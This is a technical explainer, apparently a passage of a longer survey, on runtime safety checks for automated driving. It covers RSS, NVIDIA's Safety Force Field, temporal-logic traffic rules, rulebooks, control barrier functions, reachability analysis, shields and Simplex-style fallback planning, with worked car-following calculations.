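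For one automated car among human drivers, RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a collision, if the assumptions hold. RSS defines the responsible party as the one that failed to respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is blameless by definition. The substantive part of the guarantee is the physical result about the car ahead. Other drivers can still run into the automated car, and it cannot prevent this when surrounded by traffic on a motorway. RSS also assumes that the measured gap is correct, so perception errors can invalidate the result. Mobileye tries to reduce this risk with redundant sensing.

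### Objections to RSS

The choice of parameters is open to criticism because the front car's maximum braking is unknown. If the cars in the example are exactly 51.3 m apart and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car hits it at 4.7 m/s in the worst case. A higher b_f makes such cases rarer but lengthens every gap. An infinite b_f is equivalent to treating all vehicles ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 65.4 m in the example.

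Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, because the values express what drivers may reasonably assume about one another. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, instead infers braking and acceleration limits from recorded movements and uses different settings for highways and cities. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how hard people usually brake, but they may brake much harder in an emergency.

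Long gaps also reduce road capacity. With the example's parameters, cars driving at 20 m/s and keeping exactly the RSS distance would be 40.4 m apart, and a lane of 4.5 m cars would carry about 1,600 an hour. If the cars could rely on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would fall to 22 m and the flow would rise to about 2,700 an hour. This supports Mobileye's reply that automated cars can use tighter parameters because they respond faster and brake more effectively than people.

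Laughter's data suggest that drivers often follow more closely than such a rule allows. If the front vehicle braked at 6 m/s² and the rear vehicle did the same after a one-second response time, 14.7% of all the records would end in a collision. RSS with the same values would flag nearly all of these records and some others, because it assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as the rule permits. The recordings come from a stretch where vehicles merge and change lanes, so the share may be lower elsewhere. An automated car that followed the rule there would leave gaps for other vehicles to move into, and would then have to drop back again.

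Assigning blame is also harder than applying a formula. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a driver can be responsible under RSS for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other road users. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the responsibility results from three reference models, including RSS, to check whether they depend on the model.

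*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody can derive obligations from Mobileye's RSS rules because they are written as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, so it adds a logic of obligation and permission. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. Because that interpretation is explicit, people can at least see which assumption they disagree with.

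### RSS as a runtime check

RSS also assumes that the car can always brake at b_r. Hoffmann and colleagues tested what happens when it can't, using RSS as a runtime check in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their module sits between the planner and the tracking controller and overrides the next target speed and steering angle when a distance falls below the RSS minimum.

In the main experiment, a battery fault was about to shut down an electric car just before it overtook another vehicle. A monitor predicted the shutdown one second ahead. Standard RSS cannot use such a prediction, so the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane with locked wheels. An extended version of RSS calculated whether the car could still stop in the time left. It braked as soon as the warning came, and the car stopped in its lane before the shutdown.

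The experiment demonstrates a gap in the standard rules, but it covers only one scenario, in which the warning was accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that false warnings would slow traffic but do not measure by how much. The check takes little computing time. Updating the data and evaluating the rules took about 0.3 milliseconds in total on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, compared with a response time of 100 milliseconds.

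An implementation can also enforce less than RSS requires. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, placed an RSS check around trained driving agents that were known to be unsafe. When the gap is too short, the check replaces the agent's choice with "slower". It ignores the lateral rule, because the simulator's specification lacks the necessary parameters, and it switches off during lane changes. The agents detect vehicles only up to 200 m away, and the required distance can be longer than that. A stricter variant assumes that the agent is driving at top speed and the vehicle ahead is stationary. At a top speed of 30 m/s, with the other values from the example, it would require a gap of 135 m.

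### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip company NVIDIA developed a similar method that produces limits on steering and acceleration directly. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, a standard way of coming to a stop. According to NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, a car's default procedure is to hold the current steering angle and brake. The car can instead brake in a straight line or line up with the road as it stops.

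A car that follows its safety procedure may brake harder than the procedure demands, up to a physical maximum. Its claimed set is the region of space and time it could occupy when braking between these two limits. When the claimed sets of two road users overlap, each must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would. The software checks this by testing how small changes in steering and acceleration would affect a numerical measure of the overlap. For two cars in one lane, the rear car has to brake, while the front car may drive on because slowing down would increase the overlap.

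The result is a region of permitted controls. NVIDIA's *ControlConstraints.h* defines a control as a steering angle and an acceleration, and describes the region as a cone that starts at the safety procedure, so that procedure is always available. A control must satisfy either all the constraints or two out of three. The two-out-of-three option suits a car with three separate perception systems, for which Nistér and colleagues propose a majority vote. If the requested control lies outside the region, NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field* module corrects it to a safe one.

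With constant braking at the rates used above, the claimed sets in the car-following example begin to overlap at

20² / (2 × 4) − 15² / (2 × 8) = 35.9 m

The gap is 45 m, so the basic rule accepts the +1 m/s² acceleration that RSS rejects. The difference comes from the response time, which Nistér and colleagues leave out of the rule and expect each manufacturer to add as a margin. Adding half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s² raises the required distance to the 51.3 m that RSS requires.

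The two methods differ more in dense traffic. Nistér and colleagues do not name RSS, but they criticise approaches that treat lengthwise and sideways distances separately. A car edging diagonally into a congested lane often lacks a safe distance from the car behind both lengthwise and sideways, so such an approach forbids the manoeuvre. The Safety Force Field can allow it because it compares the shapes of the two claimed sets. Much like RSS, it guarantees that a car that complies does not add to the danger, and that no collisions occur if everyone complies. Nistér and colleagues support the method with a mathematical proof but give no measured rates of crashes or false interventions.

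Nistér and colleagues keep traffic law in a separate layer so that collision avoidance does not depend on whether the software has correctly interpreted a traffic light or a solid line. As a result, a car can satisfy the Safety Force Field while stopped in the middle of a junction, blocking other traffic.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

To check a trajectory against traffic law, a mediator needs the law in a form a computer can evaluate. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviews translations of parts of the German road traffic regulations and of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

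A rule about following distance could read

G[0, 2 s] ( same_lane ∧ ahead → gap ≥ d_min )

G means "at every moment in the interval", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane during the next two seconds, the gap must be at least d_min.

The rule is unfair to a driver whom somebody has just cut off, because the gap is too short through no fault of that driver. An exception for the first three seconds after a cut-in would change the condition to

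same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut_in

where ¬ means "not" and O means "at some moment in the past interval". *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules, explains that plain linear temporal logic cannot express such durations. It therefore uses metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators.

Signal temporal logic also measures how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For the distance rule, the measure is the smallest value of gap − d_min over the interval. In the example, this difference starts at −6.3 m. If the car accelerates at +1 m/s² for two seconds while the car ahead holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 33 m and the RSS distance grows to 63.3 m. The trajectory therefore scores −30.3 m. A mediator can use this number to compare two plans that both break the rule.

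The exact wording of a rule can still change which car scores better. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives and tried alternative versions of some of them. For the clearance between vehicles, they scored either the worst moment or the sum over all moments. Suppose one car comes 0.5 m too close for one time step, and another stays 0.1 m too close for ten. The second car scores better on the worst moment (0.1 against 0.5), but the first scores better on the sum (0.5 against 1.0).

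*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses formal traffic rules to check driving actions chosen by a language model. The model ranks pairs of actions, such as "brake" and "stay in lane". The software translates each pair into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules, and computes which states the car could reach without breaking them or hitting anything. It executes the highest-ranked pair for which such states exist at every step, and falls back on a prepared safe trajectory if no pair qualifies. The computation overestimates the set of reachable states, so a non-empty set doesn't prove that a lawful trajectory exists, and a trajectory planner still has to find one.

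### Rulebooks for rules that conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that broke a lane rule to protect a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, swerving out of its lane and almost into oncoming traffic. In their other example, a Tesla broke a lane rule for its passengers' comfort when it drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

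Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a way to make such priorities explicit, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule r assigns an outcome x a number r(x) that is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

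for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

So x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose that a parked van blocks most of a lane with a solid line on its left. The car has three options, adapted here from an example by Censi and colleagues:

| Option | Collision | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the van |
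|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the solid line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If avoiding collisions ranks first and avoiding blockage second, waiting is the worst option. The choice between the other two stays open until someone ranks the line against the clearance. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks higher and squeezes past if the line does. If both rank above blockage, it waits. With an oncoming car, crossing the line would score a 1 under "Collision" and be the worst option in every case.

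*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks staying in the lane above keeping up a minimum speed, so in one scenario the planner stops behind a stationary car that blocks the lane. Stopping is sensible in a queue, but if the vehicle ahead is parked and empty, the car could wait for hours.

Chang and colleagues turn the ranking into a single score. Each broken rule adds 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four fully ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a collision, which breaks the top-ranked rule, outweighs all the other violations combined. The score counts only whether the car broke a rule, so touching the solid line and driving entirely on the wrong side receive the same penalty. Chang and colleagues therefore also record the extent of each violation.

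A ranking can also encode blame. In another example by Censi and colleagues, a car can no longer stop for an object in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car hits the object. Censi and colleagues say this captures the idea behind RSS. The example also makes the disagreement about blame concrete, because fault takes priority over how badly anyone is hurt.

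Unlike hard constraints, rulebooks do not rule out any outcome entirely. If every available action breaks a rule, a pass/fail monitor rejects them all, whereas a rulebook still identifies the least bad one. This requires rules that measure the degree of harm. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still slows down as much as it can.

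## Safe sets and the smallest correction to a command

RSS and the Safety Force Field assume a particular way of braking and calculate the distance it needs. Control engineers also use a more general method, in which they define a set of states where the car can remain safe, then look for the command closest to the planner's that keeps the car within that set. At Ford, Nageshrao and colleagues moved towards this method because hand-written rules can be too cautious and cover only the situations their designers considered.

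### Sets that a car can stay in

In the car-following example, a state consists of the gap and the speeds of the two cars. The safe set can't include every state with a positive gap, because in some of them a crash is already certain. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m behind a stationary car, and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so if it can only brake, it will crash.

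A set is forward invariant under a controller if every motion that starts in the set stays in it. It is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the limits of the actuators. A safe set has to exclude all collisions and also be control invariant. The set of states with a positive gap excludes collisions but is not control invariant. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) therefore uses the term "constraint set" for the states a designer wants to allow, which may include states from which the car cannot avoid leaving the set.

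A theorem Nagumo published in the 1940s gives a test for invariance. Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*, the set is invariant exactly when h never decreases at the edge, provided that h has a non-zero slope there. If a mediator applied this test only at the edge, the planner could drive towards the edge at full speed, and the mediator would then have to intervene abruptly.

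### The barrier condition

A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast h may fall throughout the set:

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The constant γ is positive. The value of h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as the car approaches the edge and is zero at the edge.

To see why this keeps the car in the set, multiply the condition by e^(γt). The left side becomes the rate of change of h·e^(γt), so this product never decreases. Hence

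h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

If h starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. If a measurement error or disturbance pushes the car outside the set, h becomes negative and the same condition makes it rise towards zero.

In every cycle, the mediator then projects the planner's command onto the nearest available command that meets this condition. For common vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so finding the nearest one is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, report that such controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

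For car following, they start from the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. With the speed v in m/s, this gives

h = gap − 1.8v

In the car-following example, h is 45 − 36 = 9 m. The gap is shrinking at 5 m/s, and an acceleration of a lowers h by a further 1.8a per second. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition is

−5 − 1.8a + 0.5 × 9 ≥ 0, so a ≤ −0.28 m/s²

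The mediator therefore replaces the planner's +1 m/s² with gentle braking at 0.28 m/s². If the planner keeps requesting +1 m/s² and the car ahead holds its speed, the braking peaks at about 1 m/s² after 1.7 seconds. The car then settles at 15 m/s with a gap of 27 m. With the parameters used earlier, RSS required braking at 4 m/s² immediately.

The result depends strongly on γ. At 0.2 per second, the mediator would brake at 1.8 m/s², and at 1 per second it would pass the planner's request through unchanged. A larger γ lets the car approach the edge faster and brake later.

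Real controllers hold each command for a whole cycle. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) uses a form of the condition for this case. If h(k) is the value in cycle k, it amounts to

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − η) h(k), with 0 < η ≤ 1

For cycles of 0.1 seconds, η = 0.05 corresponds to γ = 0.5 per second. The limit in the example is then −0.27 m/s², almost the same as before. This form guarantees that h is non-negative at the end of each cycle, but not in between.

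The same method works for steering. Ames, Xu and colleagues wanted to keep a car within 0.9 m of the lane centre without exceeding a lateral acceleration of 0.3 g. Their function is the distance left before the 0.9 m limit minus the distance needed to stop the sideways drift. A car 0.3 m off centre has 0.6 m left, which is enough to stop an outward drift of less than 1.9 m/s. In a simulation of a curved road at about 100 km/h, the car stayed within both limits. The roundabout study by Li, Zhang and colleagues also uses a barrier filter.

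### When the brakes are too weak for the condition

The optimisation has a solution only if some available command meets the condition. Suppose the car ahead is stationary, the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap is 36 m. Then h = 0, and the condition becomes

−20 − 1.8a ≥ 0, so a ≤ −11.1 m/s²

A car that can brake at only 8 m/s² cannot do this, so the problem is infeasible. But the car needs 25 m to stop. If it brakes fully, it violates the 1.8-second rule for 1.4 seconds, with a gap at most 2 m too short, and stops with 11 m to spare.

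An infeasible constraint therefore means only that the car cannot satisfy this inequality at this moment, and a crash may still be avoidable. The designer has to specify what the car does next, because the solver returns no usable command when it finds no solution. Full braking is the right response here, whereas repeating the last valid command could cause the crash.

The function can also be too permissive. At 30 m/s, a gap of 55 m satisfies the 1.8-second rule, but the car needs 56 m to stop. Above 28.8 m/s, the rule permits some gaps that are too short for the car to stop behind a stationary one.

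### Barriers that account for braking

One remedy is to include the stopping distance in h. For a stationary obstacle and a maximum braking rate b, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use a function equivalent to

h = gap − v² / 2b

Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore meets the condition whenever h is non-negative, so the optimisation always has a solution in that range. In the case above, h is 36 − 25 = 11 m. With γ = 0.5 per second, the mediator brakes at 5.8 m/s², which the car can do.

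This function prevents a collision but no longer enforces the 1.8-second gap. Ames, Xu and colleagues derived formulas that do both. At 20 m/s behind a stationary car, with braking at 8 m/s², their less cautious formula requires 38 m. This is 2 m more than the 36 m covered in 1.8 seconds, and the difference is the shortfall calculated above. If braking is limited to a quarter of g, the comfort limit in their simulations, the required gap grows to 86 m.

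In the car-following example, this formula gives the same answer as the simple rule if both cars can brake at 8 m/s². With the braking rates used earlier for RSS (4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front), h drops from 9 m to 2.6 m, and the mediator brakes at 0.74 m/s² if the car ahead is holding its speed. RSS brakes harder mainly because it also allows for half a second of acceleration before the car responds, whereas the formula by Ames, Xu and colleagues assumes no reaction delay.

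In the paper's simulations, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a slower car. With the simple rule, it kept the required gap but exceeded the comfort limits. With the braking-aware formulas, it kept the gap and stayed within the limits, but accelerated more slowly and started braking earlier. Like RSS, the formulas rely on correct braking rates for both cars. The paper gives them only for a few simple kinds of motion and leaves the general case open.

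In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) added a barrier filter to a learned policy that chooses the gear and wheel torque of a truck weighing 5 to 10 tonnes. The filter is designed to keep a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. Acceleration first appears in the gap's second derivative, so the filter constrains that derivative. In simulated car following, the truck avoided collisions both during and after training. But the filter's optimisation has no limit on torque or braking, so the minimum gap is guaranteed only while the truck can deliver the torque the filter selects.

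### Backup barriers and slack variables

Backup barriers extend the braking-aware approach to vehicles whose stopping distance has no simple formula. The designer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking, and a small backup set, such as standing still, that the car never leaves under this controller. In each cycle, the mediator simulates the next T seconds under the backup controller. The current state belongs to the safe set if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in the backup set.

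The mediator then applies a barrier condition to each point on the simulated path, which limits how fast the planner's command may reduce the safety margin there. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues prove that at least one command always satisfies these conditions. The backup command does, because a car executing it follows the path that the mediator has already simulated, so the margins along that path don't shrink.

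The simulation must run in every cycle and calculate how each future state depends on the current one. The horizon T also limits which speeds the safe set can include. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within two seconds only from 16 m/s or less, so with T = 2 seconds, every higher speed would fall outside the safe set, even on an empty road.

The choice of backup also affects which states the mediator treats as safe. If the backup is to brake in a straight line, the mediator treats a state as unsafe when braking would not avoid the obstacle, even if swerving would. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that backup sets are typically small and very conservative. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, enlarge the backup set by adding states from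 which a controller can reach it safely. Other methods check the planner's proposed motion together with a backup manoeuvre that follows it, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares these methods with backup barriers.

Gacsi and colleagues use a backup barrier when the left and right wheels have different grip, for example with one side on ice. Braking each side as hard as its grip allows stops the car sooner than braking both sides equally, but can spin it. Their controller limits the rotation and sideways slip and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. They tested it on a simulated four-wheel vehicle. The method requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly. They note that checking the predicted path only at separate instants, as most implementations do, may weaken the guarantee. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues point out that designers can bound this error if they know how fast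 the predicted state can change.

A slack variable is simpler to implement. It permits a violation δ of the barrier condition and adds a penalty for it:

minimise (a − a_planner)² + pδ², subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ −δ and δ ≥ 0

This problem always has a solution, but the constraint is no longer hard, and the result depends on the weight p. Suppose the planner requests +1 m/s² in the case with the stationary car 36 m ahead and the 1.8-second rule. With p = 1, the mediator brakes at the full 8 m/s². With p = 0.1, it brakes at only 2 m/s², although the car needs 5.6 m/s² to stop in time. The mediator would brake harder in later cycles, but by then it would have used up part of the gap.

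Ames, Coogan and colleagues instead apply slack to the performance goal, such as reaching the desired speed, and keep the safety condition strict. This resolves conflicts between speed and safety, but doesn't help when the brakes are too weak to meet the safety condition.

### Computing the largest safe set

All these functions describe safe sets that may be smaller than necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set. It treats driving as a game in which one player controls the car to avoid failure and the other chooses disturbances, such as braking by the car ahead, to cause it.

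*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which the worst disturbance leads to failure within a given time, whatever the car does. The states outside the tube are safe for that period. If the tube stops growing as the period gets longer, the states outside it are safe indefinitely and form the largest safe set.

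To calculate the tube, the software covers the state space with a grid and sets each point's value to its distance from failure. It then works backwards in time. At each point, it finds the car's best command against the worst disturbance, and lowers the point's value if the resulting motion leads closer to failure. States with a positive final value are safe. The calculation also yields the best evasive command for each state, which the ideal filter described earlier could apply at the edge of the set.

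The difficulty is the size of the grid. Following a car in a single lane involves three states (the gap and the two cars' speeds), so a grid with 100 values for each has a million points. Adding the following car's lateral position, heading and rate of turn gives six states and a trillion points. Storing a four-byte value for each point takes 4 terabytes. Every further vehicle adds at least two more states.

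According to *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022), grid methods typically handle no more than four state variables on standard computers. A hundredfold increase in memory allows only one more. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still says this exponential growth limits the classical method to systems with few state variables.

Leaving out state variables makes the calculation feasible but shrinks the safe set. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m behind a stationary car, cannot stop in time by braking at 8 m/s². It could avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways, which at a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s² takes 0.8 seconds and 16 m of road. A model without lateral position would classify this state as unsafe.

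Chen, Jankovic and colleagues compared safe sets from this method with those from backup barriers. They concluded that in many practical problems, a good backup policy gives a safe set close to the largest one. The comparison covers only systems small enough for a grid, so it can't show how much of the largest safe set a backup barrier misses in dense traffic.

### Shields for discrete commands

When the planner chooses from a fixed list of commands, a finite automaton can replace the barrier function. An automaton is a model with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A mediator built from one is often called a shield. To find the largest safe set of this discrete model, the designer starts with all the states that aren't failures and removes each state from which no command is guaranteed to lead to a remaining state. The designer repeats this until no more states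 can be removed.

For example, let a car's speed be the number of road cells it covers per step, and let braking reduce the speed by one before the car moves. A car at speed 2 with no free cells ahead crashes even if it brakes, so the first pass removes this state. A car at speed 3 with two free cells ahead can brake, but it then reaches speed 2 with no free cells, so the second pass removes its starting state too.

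*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid automaton, which combines an automaton with continuous motion. Each mode, such as accelerating, cruising or decelerating, has its own equations for speed and distance, as well as conditions for entering and remaining in the mode. The software predicts when the car will break a condition, so it can act between the controller's commands.

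They tested this on a simulated adaptive cruise control with a faulty controller that sent one command a second. The car started at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a vehicle moving at a constant 13.9 m/s, and had to stay more than 10 m behind it. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually fell below 10 m. With it, the following interventions took place:

| Time | Gap | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
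|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 99 m | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.0 s | 79 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

When the run ended at 15 seconds, the gap was 56 m and the car was still about 1 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on a laptop-class processor.

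These interventions were very cautious. Sarwar and colleagues calculated a maximum safe speed for each distance, assuming braking at 6 m/s². At 79 m, their formula gives 32 m/s, but the car was going only 19.4 m/s when the enforcer blocked it from accelerating. The enforcer was this cautious because its thresholds depend only on distance. With the same thresholds, it would also suppress the planner's +1 m/s² in the car-following example, where the gap is 45 m.

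The guarantee requires that every permitted state has a command leading to another permitted state, which is the discrete version of control invariance. The 10 m rule alone doesn't ensure this, because a car travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 11 m satisfies the rule, but no command can keep it from soon breaking the rule. The method also works only for classes of hybrid automata for which software can compute future states exactly, and the study assumed that the vehicle ahead never brakes.

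### Learned barriers

A neural network can replace the grid or the hand-written function and can accept many more states. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues distinguish between candidate and valid barriers, which helps show what is lost in the replacement. A function is a candidate if it is non-negative at the starting states and negative in the dangerous ones. A candidate is a valid barrier only if every state where it is non-negative has an available command that meets the barrier condition.

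Training can fit a network to examples of safe and dangerous states, and tests can reveal states where no command works. But the last requirement covers infinitely many states, so passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the network meets it. Tests couldn't prove it for the function gap − 1.8v either, but simple algebra shows that this function fails above 28.8 m/s. A network with millions of parameters is too complex to check that way.

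Small errors matter near the edge of the set. If a network underestimates the 25 m stopping distance by 2%, it accepts a gap of 24.5 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. A designer can add a margin, but choosing its size requires a bound on the network's largest error, which an average error on test data doesn't provide.

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) trains one policy for the car and another for the disturbance, then simulates both to estimate the safe set. The estimate may include unsafe states if the learned disturbance is weaker than the worst case, and it may leave out safe states if the car's learned policy is poor.

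Using a network as the backup controller preserves more of the proof. The theorem behind backup barriers requires a backup that respects the actuator limits, a known backup set and an accurate simulation. The backup doesn't have to be optimal. If the requirements are met, a badly trained network would shrink the safe set and cause more false interventions, but it would not make an unsafe state count as safe.

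## Accepting a plan only if a fallback manoeuvre exists

Backup barriers simulate a fallback manoeuvre to limit the planner's next command. A mediator can also use the simulated fallback more directly, by accepting a plan only if the car could still carry out the fallback afterwards. The planner can then be any software, because the car always keeps one checked fallback until it has another.

### The Simplex architecture

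Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Suppose a program contains a fast sorting routine that has not been proved correct and a slow one that has. The program runs the fast routine and checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, it runs the slow routine, so the result is correct whatever the fast routine does.

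A car can't redo a bad second of driving with a better program, so the check has to come before the car acts. The Simplex architecture for machines in motion has an unverified high-performance controller, a verified baseline controller and a rule for switching between them. The switch is a form of the replacement scheme described earlier. The high-performance controller's command passes if every state the command could lead to is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can bring the machine to safety. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

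According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. Neural networks are a natural later use because, like those new controllers, they perform well but have no proof of safety.

The baseline can be less capable than the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A baseline that can only keep the car in its lane and stop it may be enough for safety, even though it couldn't complete a journey.

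Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not disable the monitor. They computed part of the pendulum's recoverable region from its equations of motion. They set the rover's limits on speed and distance to obstacles by hand, because it is hard to write equations that cover every danger a vehicle might meet. In both cases, the backup controller handled the network's unsafe outputs.

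### One step of the plan, followed by a fallback

In traffic, the recoverable region depends on the road and on everyone nearby, so engineers can't tabulate it in advance. But the mediator doesn't need the whole region. It only has to find out whether a fallback exists from the state the car is about to reach. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, build on this principle. In its simplest form, the mediator does the following in every cycle:

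1. Take the next step of the planner's proposal, for example 0.1 seconds, and predict the car's state at the end of it.
2. Compute a fallback from there that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in the lane.
3. Compare the step and the whole fallback with every position that other road users could occupy at each moment.
4. If nothing overlaps, execute the step and store the fallback.
5. If something overlaps, or if step 2 finds no fallback, execute the next part of the last stored fallback.

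Induction shows that the car starts every cycle with a stored fallback that it can complete without a collision. At the beginning, the car is standing still in a safe place, and its stored fallback is to stay there. Assume the claim holds at the start of cycle k. If the mediator accepts the plan, the car executes the step, and the newly checked fallback begins where the step ends. If the mediator rejects the plan, the car executes the next piece of the old fallback. The earlier check covered that fallback to its end, so the remainder is free of collisions. If the old fallback has already ended, the car stays in its safe state. In every case, the claim holds at the start of cycle k + 1.

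This argument holds regardless of the planner's quality, but only if several other conditions are met. The mediator has to account for every road user who could get in the way, and its predictions have to include what they actually do. The car has to follow the fallback as closely as was assumed in the check, which depends on its brakes, its tyres and the road surface. The final state has to remain safe for as long as the car stays in it, and a car stopped on a motorway relies on the drivers behind to avoid it. The fallback itself can also cause injury, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

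The check must also finish on time, and the algorithm can treat a late answer as a rejection. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype supervisor that gives a negative verdict if no new trajectory arrives within a set time. On a processor made for vehicles, a check took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.53, so the slower processor is the better choice for meeting a deadline. The prototype checked only whether the car could physically follow the trajectory and how plausible the trajectory was. It did not consider obstacles, and its fallback was still unfinished.

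### The car-following example

The planner requests +1 m/s² at 20 m/s, 45 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. The mediator checks a step of 0.1 seconds followed by braking to a stop, and assumes that the car ahead starts braking at 8 m/s² immediately. The result depends on how hard the rear car can brake:

| | Own braking 8 m/s² | Own braking 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the step | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
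| Braking distance from 20.1 m/s | 25.3 m | 57.7 m |
| Distance needed | 27.3 m | 59.7 m |
| Distance available (gap plus the front car's braking distance) | 59.1 m | 59.1 m |
| Room left | 31.8 m | −0.7 m |

Comparing the stopping points is enough here, as with the RSS formula, because the rear car is faster than the front car until it stops. With full braking, the plan passes with about 32 m to spare. It fails by about 0.7 m if braking is capped at 3.5 m/s², the adaptive cruise control limit that openpilot's firmware enforces on Ford cars.

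In the second case, the car falls back on the manoeuvre it stored one cycle earlier. If both cars had been holding their speeds, the gap at that time was 45.5 m, and a plan to hold the speed for another 0.1 seconds passed the check with a margin of 0.4 m. The car now starts to brake at 3.5 m/s². Even if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from this moment, the car behind stops with 1.9 m to spare.

This protection fails if the mediator assumes the car can brake harder than it actually can. Suppose it assumes 8 m/s², but a lower layer caps braking at 3.5 m/s². If the planner keeps requesting +1 m/s² and the car ahead holds its speed, the mediator accepts every step for 3.4 seconds. By then, the car is travelling at 23.4 m/s with a gap of 22 m. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the two collide with a speed difference of about 16 m/s.

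### Predictive safety filters

The algorithm above replaces a rejected plan completely. A predictive safety filter instead projects the planner's command onto the set of commands that leave a fallback manoeuvre available, and executes the closest one.

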